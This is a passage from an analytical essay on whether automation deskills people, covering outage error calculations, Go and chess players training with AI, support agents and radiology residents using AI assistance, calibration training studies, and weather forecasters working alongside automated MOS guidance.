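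(m − a) / (d − a) = (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 37.5%

Few employers would keep a machine that failed for more than a third of the time.

Over 100,000 decisions, automation reduces the number of errors from 5,000 to 2,080. If people had kept their full skill for outages, there would be 2,030. Deskilling therefore adds 50 errors, compared with the 2,920 that automation prevents.

On the same figures, keeping people in practice could easily cause more errors than it prevents. A person is three percentage points more likely than the machine to make an error on a live case. The practice would do net harm if people needed to handle more than about 1.7% of ordinary cases to keep their skill. Practice in which the machine's decision still stands would avoid these extra errors.

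The calculation is much less favourable where the machine is no better than the people it replaces. If both get 5% of decisions wrong, the average error rate with outages is 5.05%, so automation makes them slightly worse. Nearly half of the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed were ties of this sort.

### When outages are costly, shared or invisible

So far every error has counted the same. Errors during an outage may do more damage, because cases pile up and people have no time to check their work. If each one does as much damage as ten ordinary errors, the damage per 100 decisions rises from the equivalent of 2.08 ordinary errors to 2.98, still well below the 5 of manual work. Outage errors would have to be about 30 times as harmful as ordinary ones before manual work became the better choice. They would have to be about 59 times as harmful if the outages come from crises, such as storms, that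 would have made errors just as harmful for people who had always worked by hand.

It also matters whether different sites fail at the same time. Suppose 100 clinics each make 1,000 decisions a day, and each clinic's machine is down on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one clinic is down on a typical day, and the 100 clinics make about 2,080 errors in total. The chance that ten or more are down on the same day is less than one in ten million.

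Now suppose that all 100 machines rely on one data centre. On 99 days out of 100, the clinics together make about 2,000 errors a day. On the remaining day they make 10,000. The daily average is still 2,080, so the original calculation gives the same answer, but the bad day has twice as many errors as any day of manual work.

This can reverse the result if the clinics can correct only a limited number of errors at once. Suppose they share a team that can find and correct 5,000 errors a day, just enough to handle those from manual work. Ignoring small daily fluctuations, the team corrects every error under manual work, and also under automation with independent failures. With a shared failure, it misses 5,000 errors on the bad day, an average of 50 a day overall. Automation with shared failures therefore produces fewer errors in total than manual work, but more that do harm.

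Each person may also do worse work when all the machines fail at once. If only one clinic's machine fails, that clinic can borrow an experienced colleague or send patients elsewhere, but it can do neither when every clinic's machine has failed. The table shows the results if people get 40% of decisions wrong during a shared failure. Manual work produces 5 errors per 100 decisions throughout.

| Assumption about outages | Cost per 100 decisions, in ordinary errors, with outages 1% of the time | Share of time in outages at which automation stops paying |
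|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.08 | 37.5% |
| Each outage error costs ten times as much | 2.98 | 3.1% |
| People get 40% wrong in an outage | 2.38 | 7.9% |
| Both changes together | 5.98 | 0.75% |

If outages occur 1% of the time, manual work is better only when both changes happen together. That is likely, because losing outside help raises the error rate and also leaves more of the damage unrepaired. An employer looking only at its own site's record of short, manageable failures could easily miss this.

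Finally, the calculation includes only outages that people know about and take over from. A machine can also keep giving answers after something has gone wrong. Suppose that once a year a fault raises its error rate from 2% to 30%. If staff notice within a day, the average for the year is about 2.08%. If they take 60 days, it is 6.6%, which is worse than manual work even with no outages. Automation and manual work break even if staff take about 39 days to notice.

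People who have kept their skills might notice some faults sooner, but other faults would be hard for anyone to see. If a lending program starts to refuse good applicants, no defaults will reveal the mistake, because those applicants never receive loans. D'Amour's work on hidden outcomes implies that, for the same reason, a bank may not know whether its program's normal error rate is really 2%. The bank would then be relying on a favourable calculation without knowing one of its most important numbers.

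### How far the calculator comparison goes

A calculator almost never breaks down or gets a sum wrong, so we can learn little from the history of calculators about outages or undetected faults. When an answer is wrong, the user has usually pressed a wrong key and can often tell. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 and gets 3,990 can spot the mistake just by remembering that 20 times 20 is 400.

A calculator also leaves its user to decide what to calculate. A student with a word problem has to work out which quantities matter, decide whether to multiply or divide, and make sense of the result. This may be why problem-solving improved in the studies that Ellington reviewed, since students who spent less time on arithmetic could spend more on these steps.

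The comparison holds fairly well for machines that perform one defined step. A loan officer who chooses which of an applicant's debts to count, and lets a program calculate the debt-to-income ratio, still practises most of the job. So does a psychiatrist who rates a patient on Wittman's scale and lets a formula add up the ratings.

This view is less convincing when the machine also decides what the problem is. Margondai and colleagues argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, and that generative AI can do the composing too. Unlike a calculator, it also adapts to its user. Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, gives the example of children who have a chatbot summarise *Twelfth Night* and so may never learn to wrestle with Shakespeare. A child who asks the same chatbot what an unfamiliar word means, and then keeps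 reading, is using it much more like a calculator.

Margondai and colleagues present this difference as a hypothesis with early and limited support. If they are right, the effect on skill depends less on how advanced a machine is than on which part of the work its user still does. Even with calculators, the students who kept their skills had teachers who still taught the methods and researchers who tested them without the machine. An employer who automates a job would have to arrange similar teaching and testing.

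## The view that machines can provide more practice than they remove

Critics of delegation and people who think it is worthwhile overall usually agree that automation takes practice away. A third group disputes this, because ordinary work often gives people little clear feedback. A machine could give people many more cases to practise on, an immediate second opinion on each, and an example of how uncertain to be.

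*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes how a software company trained its customer-support agents before it introduced an AI assistant. Managers held short weekly coaching sessions, but had time to review only a small fraction of each agent's chats. They often told agents that their chats took too long without suggesting ways to shorten them, such as asking more questions at the start. An assistant that offers suggestions during live chats gives agents much more to learn from, provided the suggestions are good.

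### More cases and more opponents

A doctor may need years to see a few thousand examples of one condition, but a computer can present them much faster. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 cases of lumps in the thyroid gland, and their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. The 18 radiology residents improved from 69.9% to 74.2%, while the eight readers from other departments did not improve significantly, so the extra cases may have helped mainly people who already knew what to look for. When the readers then had AI assistance, their accuracy rose to 75.8%. This gain was larger than the one from practice, which supports the case for relying on the machine instead.

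*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a small randomised trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with diagnostic software, or face to face with an expert. They later scored 38, 52 and 54 on average, respectively. Both groups with help did much better than the group without it, but the groups were too small to show that software is nearly as good as an expert.

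Machines can also act as opponents. Chess computers reached Western European players in 1977 but Soviet players only in 1989, and Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay to estimate the computers' effect. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the finding that weaker players with few chances to train benefited from the computers. At that time the computers played worse than the best humans, so they were more useful as sparring partners than as teachers.

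### What professional Go players learned

The best-documented case of people learning from a stronger machine is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Other very strong programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began to train with them heavily. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during matches, so their tournament moves show how well they play unaided.

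*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice. If the program's choice gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move was rated three percentage points worse. By this measure, professionals improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and sharply afterwards.

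Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison for 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the programs became available, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players made fewer large mistakes, and the younger and less skilled professionals improved most.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the program's moves, but Shin and colleagues found signs that the players had learned more than that. About 60% of moves differed from the program's choice, and these also improved in quality. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

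*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a 2020 analysis of professional Go games, found that players improved little between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. They improved after that, as analysis tools spread. Before the release, players could study AlphaGo's games against Lee but couldn't use the program to analyse their own. Feedback on their own decisions may therefore have taught them more than watching a better player did, although some of the delay could be the time it takes to learn.

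Later work suggests that professional Go had begun to change before AlphaGo arrived. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several of them. It was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when no program could yet beat a top player. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has since stayed above its old level. Professionals now handle more complicated positions, but their error rates still climb as fights accumulate, while those of strong programs stay low.

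*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) adds that AI disrupted players' choice of openings only modestly and briefly compared with four centuries of recorded play. This finding concerns the variety of openings, so it doesn't contradict the improvement in the quality of moves. But it is a reason not to treat the burst of new moves after 2016 as permanent.

The Go studies have no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but the improvement was so sudden after decades of little change that the programs probably caused much of it. The studies are less useful for judging automation in general, because Go programs didn't take over anyone's job. Professionals still play every move themselves, so the programs added practice without removing any.

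### Chess players who could choose their feedback

Amateurs with a similar tool seem to gain much less. On Lichess, a free chess site, players can ask a program far stronger than any human to analyse a finished game move by move. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed about 52,000 people through up to 50 games each against the site's practice bots. Players had a 21% chance of requesting an analysis after a win, but only an 11% chance after a loss. In a simple comparison, players who had analysed more losses later played better, while those who had analysed more wins played slightly worse.

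Even the benefit of analysing losses disappeared when Riedl and Bogert allowed for motivation. Keen players request more analyses but would improve faster than others even without them, so a simple comparison overstates the program's effect. To correct for this, the researchers used two factors that should affect whether a player requests an analysis without directly affecting their play: whether the player had used the feature before, and how many games other people had analysed that day. After this correction, the average effect on performance was zero.

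The correction is open to question, since keen players probably discover the feature sooner. Everyone in the study was also practising against machines already and could use the site's puzzles. The result therefore suggests only that the analysis added little to other practice, not that machines can't teach chess.

Riedl and Bogert found two further drawbacks. Stronger players were more willing to examine their losses and seemed to gain more from each analysis, so the tool tended to widen the gap between them and weaker players. Players also chose a narrower range of openings after site updates that changed the analysis feature, but a wider range after other updates. If a whole profession learns from one program, its members may become more alike in what they notice and miss.

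### Support agents during outages

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant that might teach support agents their work while doing part of it for them. The assistant uses OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies, which agents could accept, edit or ignore. In data on 5,172 agents, those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

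To find out whether these agents had learned anything or were only copying good answers, the researchers looked at outages of a few minutes to a few hours, when the assistant stopped making suggestions. In outages one month after agents got the assistant, they weren't much faster than they had been before it arrived. In outages after three months, they were faster. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, cites these results as a sign that the assistant did not deskill the workforce.

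The evidence is encouraging but not strong. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the assistant arrived, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to do better without help than with it, so the chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so shorter chats were not necessarily better.

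In the support study, agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that agents may learn by revising a suggested reply and seeing how the customer reacts, unlike students who copy complete solutions from a chatbot and so skip the exercise. But the study counted copying a suggestion word for word as following it, so the customer's reaction may matter more than the revision. An agent who tries an unfamiliar reply sees within minutes whether it works, while a student who copies the solution to an equation gets no such response.

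The best agents, however, solved slightly fewer customers' problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Even so, these agents followed its suggestions more and more often. They probably learned little from the assistant, which was trained on conversations like theirs. A company could therefore train its newcomers faster while its experts gradually stop working out their own replies.

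### Radiology residents with AI support

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Italy to rate lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. The residents scored each of six lung regions from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 18. They rated 50 images alone, 50 with an AI system's scores available on request, and 50 with the scores always on display. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's scores in 70% of cases.

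The residents made smaller errors with AI support. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with the button and 0.813 with the constant display. But agreement would also rise if everyone copied the same machine. The researchers didn't test the residents without AI afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything from using it.

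The study does contain some evidence that the residents kept thinking for themselves. When the AI was wrong by more than three points, their average error stayed just under three. They were less able to resist smaller mistakes. As the AI's error grew from two points to three, the residents' error grew at about the same rate.

Most residents said they consulted the AI for feedback, such as a second opinion, and they preferred to see its scores after forming their own. Forming their own scores first also protects them from being swayed by an adviser's estimate without noticing, an effect that Koehler and Beauregard found.

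### Learning how uncertain to be

A November 2026 experiment did test people after taking the machine away. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, recruited 300 novices online to look at images of white blood cells. Half of the cells were "blasts", immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many. Participants gave the probability that each cell was a blast. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result later.

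Participants began with 40 labelled examples. They then judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an image-recognition model's prediction instead, again after making their own judgement. In the final test they saw neither answers nor predictions, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

The model was right about 94% of the time, and the participants knew this. The researchers divided them into three groups of 100 and showed each group the model's predictions in a different form. One group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for the model's accuracy. The model had been trained to predict the averaged judgements of skilled people, so its probabilities reflected a human level of doubt. Another group saw probabilities adjusted to match the model's real accuracy, which put more than 80% of the cells at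 10% or below or at 90% or above. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

| What participants saw | Calibration error of the display | Participants' calibration error before seeing the model | Participants' calibration error in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Probabilities matched to the model's accuracy | 0.005 | 0.062 | Little change |
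| "Blast" or "non-blast" only | Not applicable | 0.067 | Little change |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. At the start, almost half of all judgements were at most 10% or at least 90%, though participants classified only about 70% of cells correctly. The researchers fitted a curve relating stated probabilities to results. Leaving aside a small general bias, the curve implies that when a typical participant in the cautious group said 90%, about 65% of the cells were blasts. After that group had seen the model, the figure was about 77%, so they were still overconfident, but less than before.

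Participants had learned only a general level of caution, which a scorecard can also teach. They had not learned which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, and resolution improved no more clearly with the cautious display than with the others. The groups still looked much the same after the researchers removed the effect of any uniform shift in confidence.

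Simply telling people to be less certain might have worked as well. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show that people need a model to learn caution. It also covered one task in a single session, and nobody knows whether the improvement would last a week or carry over to a different kind of image.

### Why an honest signal can teach badly

Probabilities must match a model's accuracy to describe it best, but to teach a novice best they must set an example that suits someone who is right much less often than the model.

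Suppose a novice is right 70% of the time and copies the confidence of a well-calibrated model by putting 94% on every answer. Her Brier score is 0.7 × 0.06² + 0.3 × 0.94² = 0.268, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time, even though she knows something about the cells. If she copies a more cautious display and puts 80% on every answer, her score is 0.22. Putting 70% on every answer would score 0.21, the best she can do without learning to tell her stronger answers from her weaker ones.

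A more accurate model makes the problem worse. A perfect and perfectly calibrated model would display only 0% and 100%, which would give the learner the right answer but no example of doubt. The best display also changes as the learner improves. Someone who is right 90% of the time will become underconfident if they copy a display that stays around 75%.

A display designed for teaching can mislead people when the model is also helping with real decisions. A doctor who sees 75% from a model that is nearly always right in such cases may give the model's advice too little weight. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser's probabilities were more extreme. They recommend keeping the teaching display separate and openly labelled, with the model's accurate probabilities still available.

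### Which workplace systems could teach

The tasks in these studies had clear answers, or at least answers experts agreed on. Many of the learners also had a strong reason to improve. Professional Go players earn their living by playing well, while the Lichess players, who mostly played for fun, tended to avoid looking at their losses.

Whether a tool was designed to teach seems to matter less. The Lichess analysis is meant to help people learn, but it had no measurable effect on average. The support assistant was meant to help agents answer customers, and they may have learned from it anyway. They still had to send a reply and deal with the customer's response.

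Some ordinary systems also let people practise judgement and check it against outcomes. A programmer who edits an AI's suggested code and runs automated tests finds out within minutes whether it works. If an AI agent writes the code, tests it and fixes the errors, the programmer sees only the finished product. The first arrangement gives the programmer much more to learn from, even though both might use the same model.

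Machines have a harder time providing useful practice in lending and hiring, because many of the outcomes are slow or hidden. A program can give a loan officer an immediate second opinion, but that doesn't show whether the officer's decision was right. If the program learned from the bank's past decisions, it may repeat their mistakes. The manager in Einhorn and Hogarth's example, who hired no better than chance, could practise against a program trained on his own choices and learn only to repeat them.

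Where outcomes exist, replacing lost practice may take little time. The insurance assessor who lost 190 claims a year to a program could replace them by judging about four old claims a week and checking how each turned out. But a program that settles claims won't provide this practice unless her employer arranges it. The Lichess results suggest that if the practice is optional, the people who need it most may be the least likely to do it.

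## Does seeing outcomes make people better calibrated?

Seeing outcomes may not make people better calibrated. Some professionals who see the results of their predictions every day are very well calibrated, but in laboratory studies people have often stayed overconfident however many correct answers they saw. This matters for automation because the view that delegation erodes judgement assumes that people were learning from the outcomes they used to see. If a loan officer watches her loans for twenty years and never gets better at knowing how far to trust herself, she loses no calibration when a program takes over the loans.

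### Forecasters with good records

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. In 1965 the US weather service began attaching a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. Murphy and Winkler reported good results in 1977 for forecasts of rain and of the day's highest and lowest temperatures. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, says that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and that all three groups get regular feedback.

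Few jobs offer better conditions for learning than weather forecasting. Twice a day, US forecasters gave a probability of rain for each of the next three 12-hour periods, and within two days they knew whether it had rained in each one. That makes six probabilities a day for each place, or about 2,190 a year. If five forecasters shared the shifts equally, each would make the same kind of forecast more than 400 times a year.

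Weather forecasters could also consult records of how earlier forecasts had turned out. In 1967 the weather service's Central Region published a memorandum on using one such record, its "verification printout", to improve rain forecasts. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes a survey of 689 forecasters, which included questions about what information they received on their own accuracy and whether it changed their forecasts. About half of the forecasters considered how they thought the public would interpret the probability they gave. Some of these moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain. The survey also found some confusion about probability among the forecasters, and Murphy and Winkler recommended training them in it.

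The best evidence from outside weather offices comes from a tournament in which volunteers predicted world events for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years, on 344 questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Forecasters could see their place on a leaderboard and their average Brier score, which changed whenever a question closed. On average, they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. The political experts in an earlier long-term study by Philip Tetlock, who had no such scores, were persistently overconfident.

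The volunteers were just as well calibrated in the first month, when their confidence averaged 59% and their accuracy 57%. Most of them had probably seen few outcomes by then, so the scores may not explain their calibration. Everyone in the tournament received scores, so there was no group without them for comparison. The good start may instead reflect the volunteers' education (nearly two-thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate) and the website's requirement that they give a probability to every possible outcome, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

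The researchers did test one kind of training by assigning it at random. Before making any forecasts, some volunteers took a one-hour online course that warned them about overconfidence. It included a quiz in which they stated how sure they were of each answer and then learned how accurate they had been. Among people who worked alone, those who took the course were overconfident by 2.0 percentage points over the following year. Those who did not take it were overconfident by 4.3 points, even though they saw outcomes and leaderboards during that year.

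Being scored also did not fix the forecasters' worst mistakes. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time, less often than when they said they were 95% sure. Moore and colleagues still compare their volunteers to weather forecasters, whose average Brier score for the next day's rain was 0.13. The volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week before a question closed. This comparison is fairly weak because a Brier score depends partly on how uncertain the events are, and many political questions are nearly settled a week before they close.

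### Why outcomes alone teach so little

Hegeman and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, are much less hopeful that seeing outcomes helps. They conclude from earlier work by Baranski and Petrusic (1994) and Martin and Mandel (2025) that neither learning the outcome nor being paid according to a scoring rule improves calibration. In their own white-blood-cell experiment, participants were still badly overconfident, on average, after seeing 100 correct answers.

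To judge her calibration, someone who often says "90%" needs to know what share of those judgements came true. Each outcome contributes a little to that figure, but she won't see it unless somebody keeps count. If she is right in 75 cases out of 100, she sees three successes for every failure, and she can probably find an excuse for each failure.

A Brier score can show a forecaster that she has room to improve, but not whether she should be bolder or more cautious. If she is right 70% of the time, she scores 0.22 whether she always says 80% or always says 60%.

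Seeing each outcome can make people less consistent. In one forecasting experiment, feedback after every judgement reduced people's tendency to forecast too high but made their forecasts more erratic. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall error did not clearly fall.

Training has worked better when it showed people how often they were right at each level of confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and say how sure they were of each answer. After each session, every participant received their scores and a graph of their calibration, and discussed the results with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants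 seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A general course in probability may therefore be a poor replacement for practice at work. For example, a doctor who learns to be cautious about trivia questions may still be just as overconfident about X-rays.

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback. Participants forecast the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but feedback on how well they had separated likely winners from likely losers did not improve any aspect of their performance. This may be because it showed them that they were bad at separating the two but gave them no information about football that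 would help them do it better.

### Learning the subject and learning caution

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) shows how separate these two skills are. In the experiment, 84 students viewed slides of paintings and sculptures and judged how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, some students received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, others attended a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. All of them then judged another 100 slides.

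| What students received | Overconfidence on hard slides | Overconfidence on easy slides | Correct on hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on their own calibration | 18.8 points, then 10.6 | 4.2 points, then −2.2 | 56%, then 58% |
| Lecture on art history | 17.6 points, then 18.4 | 4.1 points, then 11.2 | 57%, then 71% |
| Neither | 18.8 points, then 16.8 | 4.9 points, then 2.3 | 58%, then 60% |

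The lecture taught students enough about art that they got many more of the hard slides right. But their confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy, and on the easy slides they became clearly more overconfident. The students who saw their own graphs learned almost nothing about art but became more cautious. They became slightly too cautious on the easy slides, which suggests that they had lowered their confidence on all the slides.

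Stone and Opel did not include a group that was told only whether each answer was right, so their experiment can't show what effect seeing outcomes alone would have had. They do describe an older study in which people who had looked at labelled samples of European and American handwriting classified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people who had seen no samples. Cases with known answers can teach people what to look for, at least in a task this simple. The nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe probably learned the signs of infection in a similar way. Such learning improves resolution, but it can do so without improving calibration.

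Weather forecasting fits this picture. Forecasters saw many cases, which taught them to tell a wet day from a dry one, and they also wrote down a probability each time and could check those probabilities against the weather. Hegeman and colleagues point out that it often takes 100 or more judgements to measure one person's miscalibration. On the figures above, a forecaster makes that many in about three months. A manager who hires six people a year would need more than 16 years, even if she wrote down a probability for each hire.

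Murphy and Daan reported in 1984 that feedback on calibration helped forecasters who were already working in weather offices. This suggests that seeing the weather each day had not been enough to make them well calibrated.

### Snellman's warning

While Murphy and Winkler were collecting their evidence, computers were taking over much of the work of forecasting. Computer models of the atmosphere began to reach US forecasters in time for daily use in 1958, and forecasts improved dramatically. From 1972, a system called Model Output Statistics (MOS) turned the models' output into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain in Boise tomorrow, which a forecaster could pass on to the public unchanged.

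Leonard Snellman, chief scientist of the weather service's Western Region, thought too many forecasters were relying on the machine's forecasts without using their own judgement. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, called this habit "meteorological cancer". A forecaster could come to work, accept the machine's numbers, put them into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. The incentives made this worse, because supervisors usually criticised forecasters who departed from the machine's forecast and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right.

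Some managers wanted forecasters to concentrate on the first few hours and leave the rest of the forecast to the machine. Snellman objected that forecasters would then be out of practice in a crisis, like an athlete playing a close game without having trained. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather map. Those discussions were also a form of practice, though verification scores would not record it. New forecasters still learned the theory, but Sawyer wondered whether they understood the atmosphere as well as those who had discussed it every day.

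Snellman did not oppose computers, and he mocked the "wise old forecasters" who had said in the 1950s that machines would never produce a decent forecast. The national centre's 30-hour charts stopped improving after 1969, and he thought this was probably both because forecasters had started to lean on the models and because the models themselves had stopped improving. In Chicago, forecasts got slightly worse for six years and then recovered. Snellman suspected that reliance on the models, which he called a "cancer", had caused the decline, but admitted that he needed more information. He joked that, by the same reasoning, Chicago's forecasts had improved after 1951 because he had left the office that year.

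### Ranking offices against the machine

His region had already begun to test a remedy. In the winter of 1974–75 its forecasters were barely more accurate than MOS, although they could see the MOS forecast before making their own. *The MAN/MOS Program* (MacDonald, 1977) describes how staff at the regional headquarters looked for the reason. They calculated what the Brier scores would have been if the old forecasts had been allowed to differ from MOS only by a set amount, and they tried different limits. With a limit of 50 points, for example, a forecaster's 20% became 30% when the MOS forecast was 80%.

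The scores would have been much better if no forecaster had gone more than 20 points from MOS. Forecasters were generally right about which way to move, but they were overconfident and moved too far. Suppose MOS gives a 40% chance of rain, a forecaster sees signs of rain on the satellite pictures that MOS did not take into account and raises the chance to 80%, and it rains on 55% of such days. The average Brier score is 0.27 for MOS and 0.31 for the forecaster. If the forecaster had gone only to 60%, the score would have been 0.25, better than either.

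This doesn't quite fit Snellman's complaint that forecasters followed the machine blindly, although a forecaster can have both faults and may copy MOS on most days and overreact on the others. But the analysis suggests that these forecasters had kept a good deal of skill and were misjudging how much it was worth. Seeing the weather after every forecast hadn't corrected that misjudgement.

The new programme started in December 1975. Headquarters advised forecasters to start from the MOS number and depart from it only for good reasons. Every week it sent each of the nine forecast offices a list of that office's errors beside those of MOS, and a table ranking the offices by how much better their Brier scores were than those of MOS. Comparing each office with MOS made the ranking fairer, because forecasters in a dry city would otherwise look better than those in a wet one.

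In the first winter's 12,833 forecasts, every office beat MOS in all three forecast periods. The average Brier score was 0.098 for the forecasters and 0.111 for MOS, an improvement of about 12%. Improvements ranged from 8% in Great Falls, Montana, to 23% in San Francisco. When headquarters repeated its test on the new forecasts, moving them closer to MOS made them worse overall, so forecasters were no longer departing too far from MOS. Only the forecasts for the last 12-hour period would still have been slightly better if they had stayed closer to MOS.

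The lead was smaller in the seasons that followed. The table compares the western offices' lead over MOS with the National Weather Service's (1981) figures for forecast offices nationwide.

| Improvement on the MOS Brier score | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide, April 1974 to March 1975 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Nationwide, April 1975 to March 1976 | 11.0% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
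| Nationwide, April 1976 to March 1977 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Western offices, December 1975 to March 1976 | 18.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Western offices, March to October 1976 | 11.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Western offices, October 1976 to January 1977 | 12.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |

The year before the programme, the western offices had almost no lead over MOS, while offices nationwide led by about 6% on average. A year after it began, the western lead was roughly twice the national one. The two sets of figures cover different stations and months. The region also began its programme after a poor winter, so some recovery might have come anyway, but it is hard to explain the whole change that way.

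It is much harder to say which part of the programme worked. At the same time, the region introduced the weekly error figures, the competition and the advice about starting from MOS. It also taught forecasters about the machine's weaknesses through visits and a videotape. MacDonald credits all of them. Snellman put most weight on motivation, and thought San Francisco owed some of its success to always having moving satellite pictures available. The speed of the improvement supports him on motivation, because forecasters who had lost their skill would probably have needed more than one winter to relearn it.

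Purcell describes a similar case in Canada. In 2001 a forecast centre covering the prairies handed its extended forecasts entirely to the computer, mainly because of workload. Complaints increased, especially from meteorologists who were sure they could do better. That same year, the centre's Winnipeg office began checking its public forecasts in detail. Its official forecasts improved considerably, which Purcell attributes to the results of these checks and to a revival of short-term forecasting techniques. This case also has no comparison group.

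### A shrinking lead over better machines

Temperature forecasts suggest that the national lead fell because the machine improved much faster than the forecasters, rather than because of the decline that Snellman feared. Between 1966 and 1976, the forecasters' average error fell from 4.0 to 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, while the machine's fell from 5.3 to 3.7. The National Weather Service also suggests that the rain guidance improved in 1976 because MOS began to use a more detailed model of the atmosphere.

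These records can't show whether forecasters could still do the job alone. The forecasters always had the machine's forecast available, so their scores measure the person and the machine together. A forecaster could lose half of their unaided skill and still produce better forecasts every year because the machine's forecasts were improving.

Average scores can also hide what forecasters contribute. The western offices compared their airport forecasts with those of MOS from March to December 1976. In 254 cases the cloud base was 100 feet or lower. MOS had forecast at least 2,000 feet in 155 of them, and the forecasters had done so in 46. Yet the two got almost the same official score from the weather service. Low cloud was so rare that someone who always forecast at least 2,000 feet would have been right 90% of the time, slightly more often than either MOS or the forecasters.

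The worry about disuse returned as the models improved. The meteorologist Lance Bosart warned in 2003 that forecasters' skills could deteriorate if they did not use them. In 2006, Stuart, Market and colleagues reported on a forum attended by as many as 200 people from the profession in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*. By then, US forecasters mostly edited digital maps that started from a model's output, and some said they spent more time producing graphics and text than working out what the weather was doing.

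One suggestion at the forum was that forecasters should become managers who let the system run and step in at critical moments, as airline pilots do. Snellman's comparison with an athlete is the obvious objection to relying on rare interventions alone, but Stuart and colleagues also wanted training throughout a forecaster's career and a scoring system that gave almost immediate feedback and made it easy to compare a forecaster's work with the models'. They wanted the scores to concentrate on difficult and dangerous weather, where they thought experienced forecasters added most.

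Models that learn directly from past weather data have since improved forecasts further. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the centre's official forecasts did.

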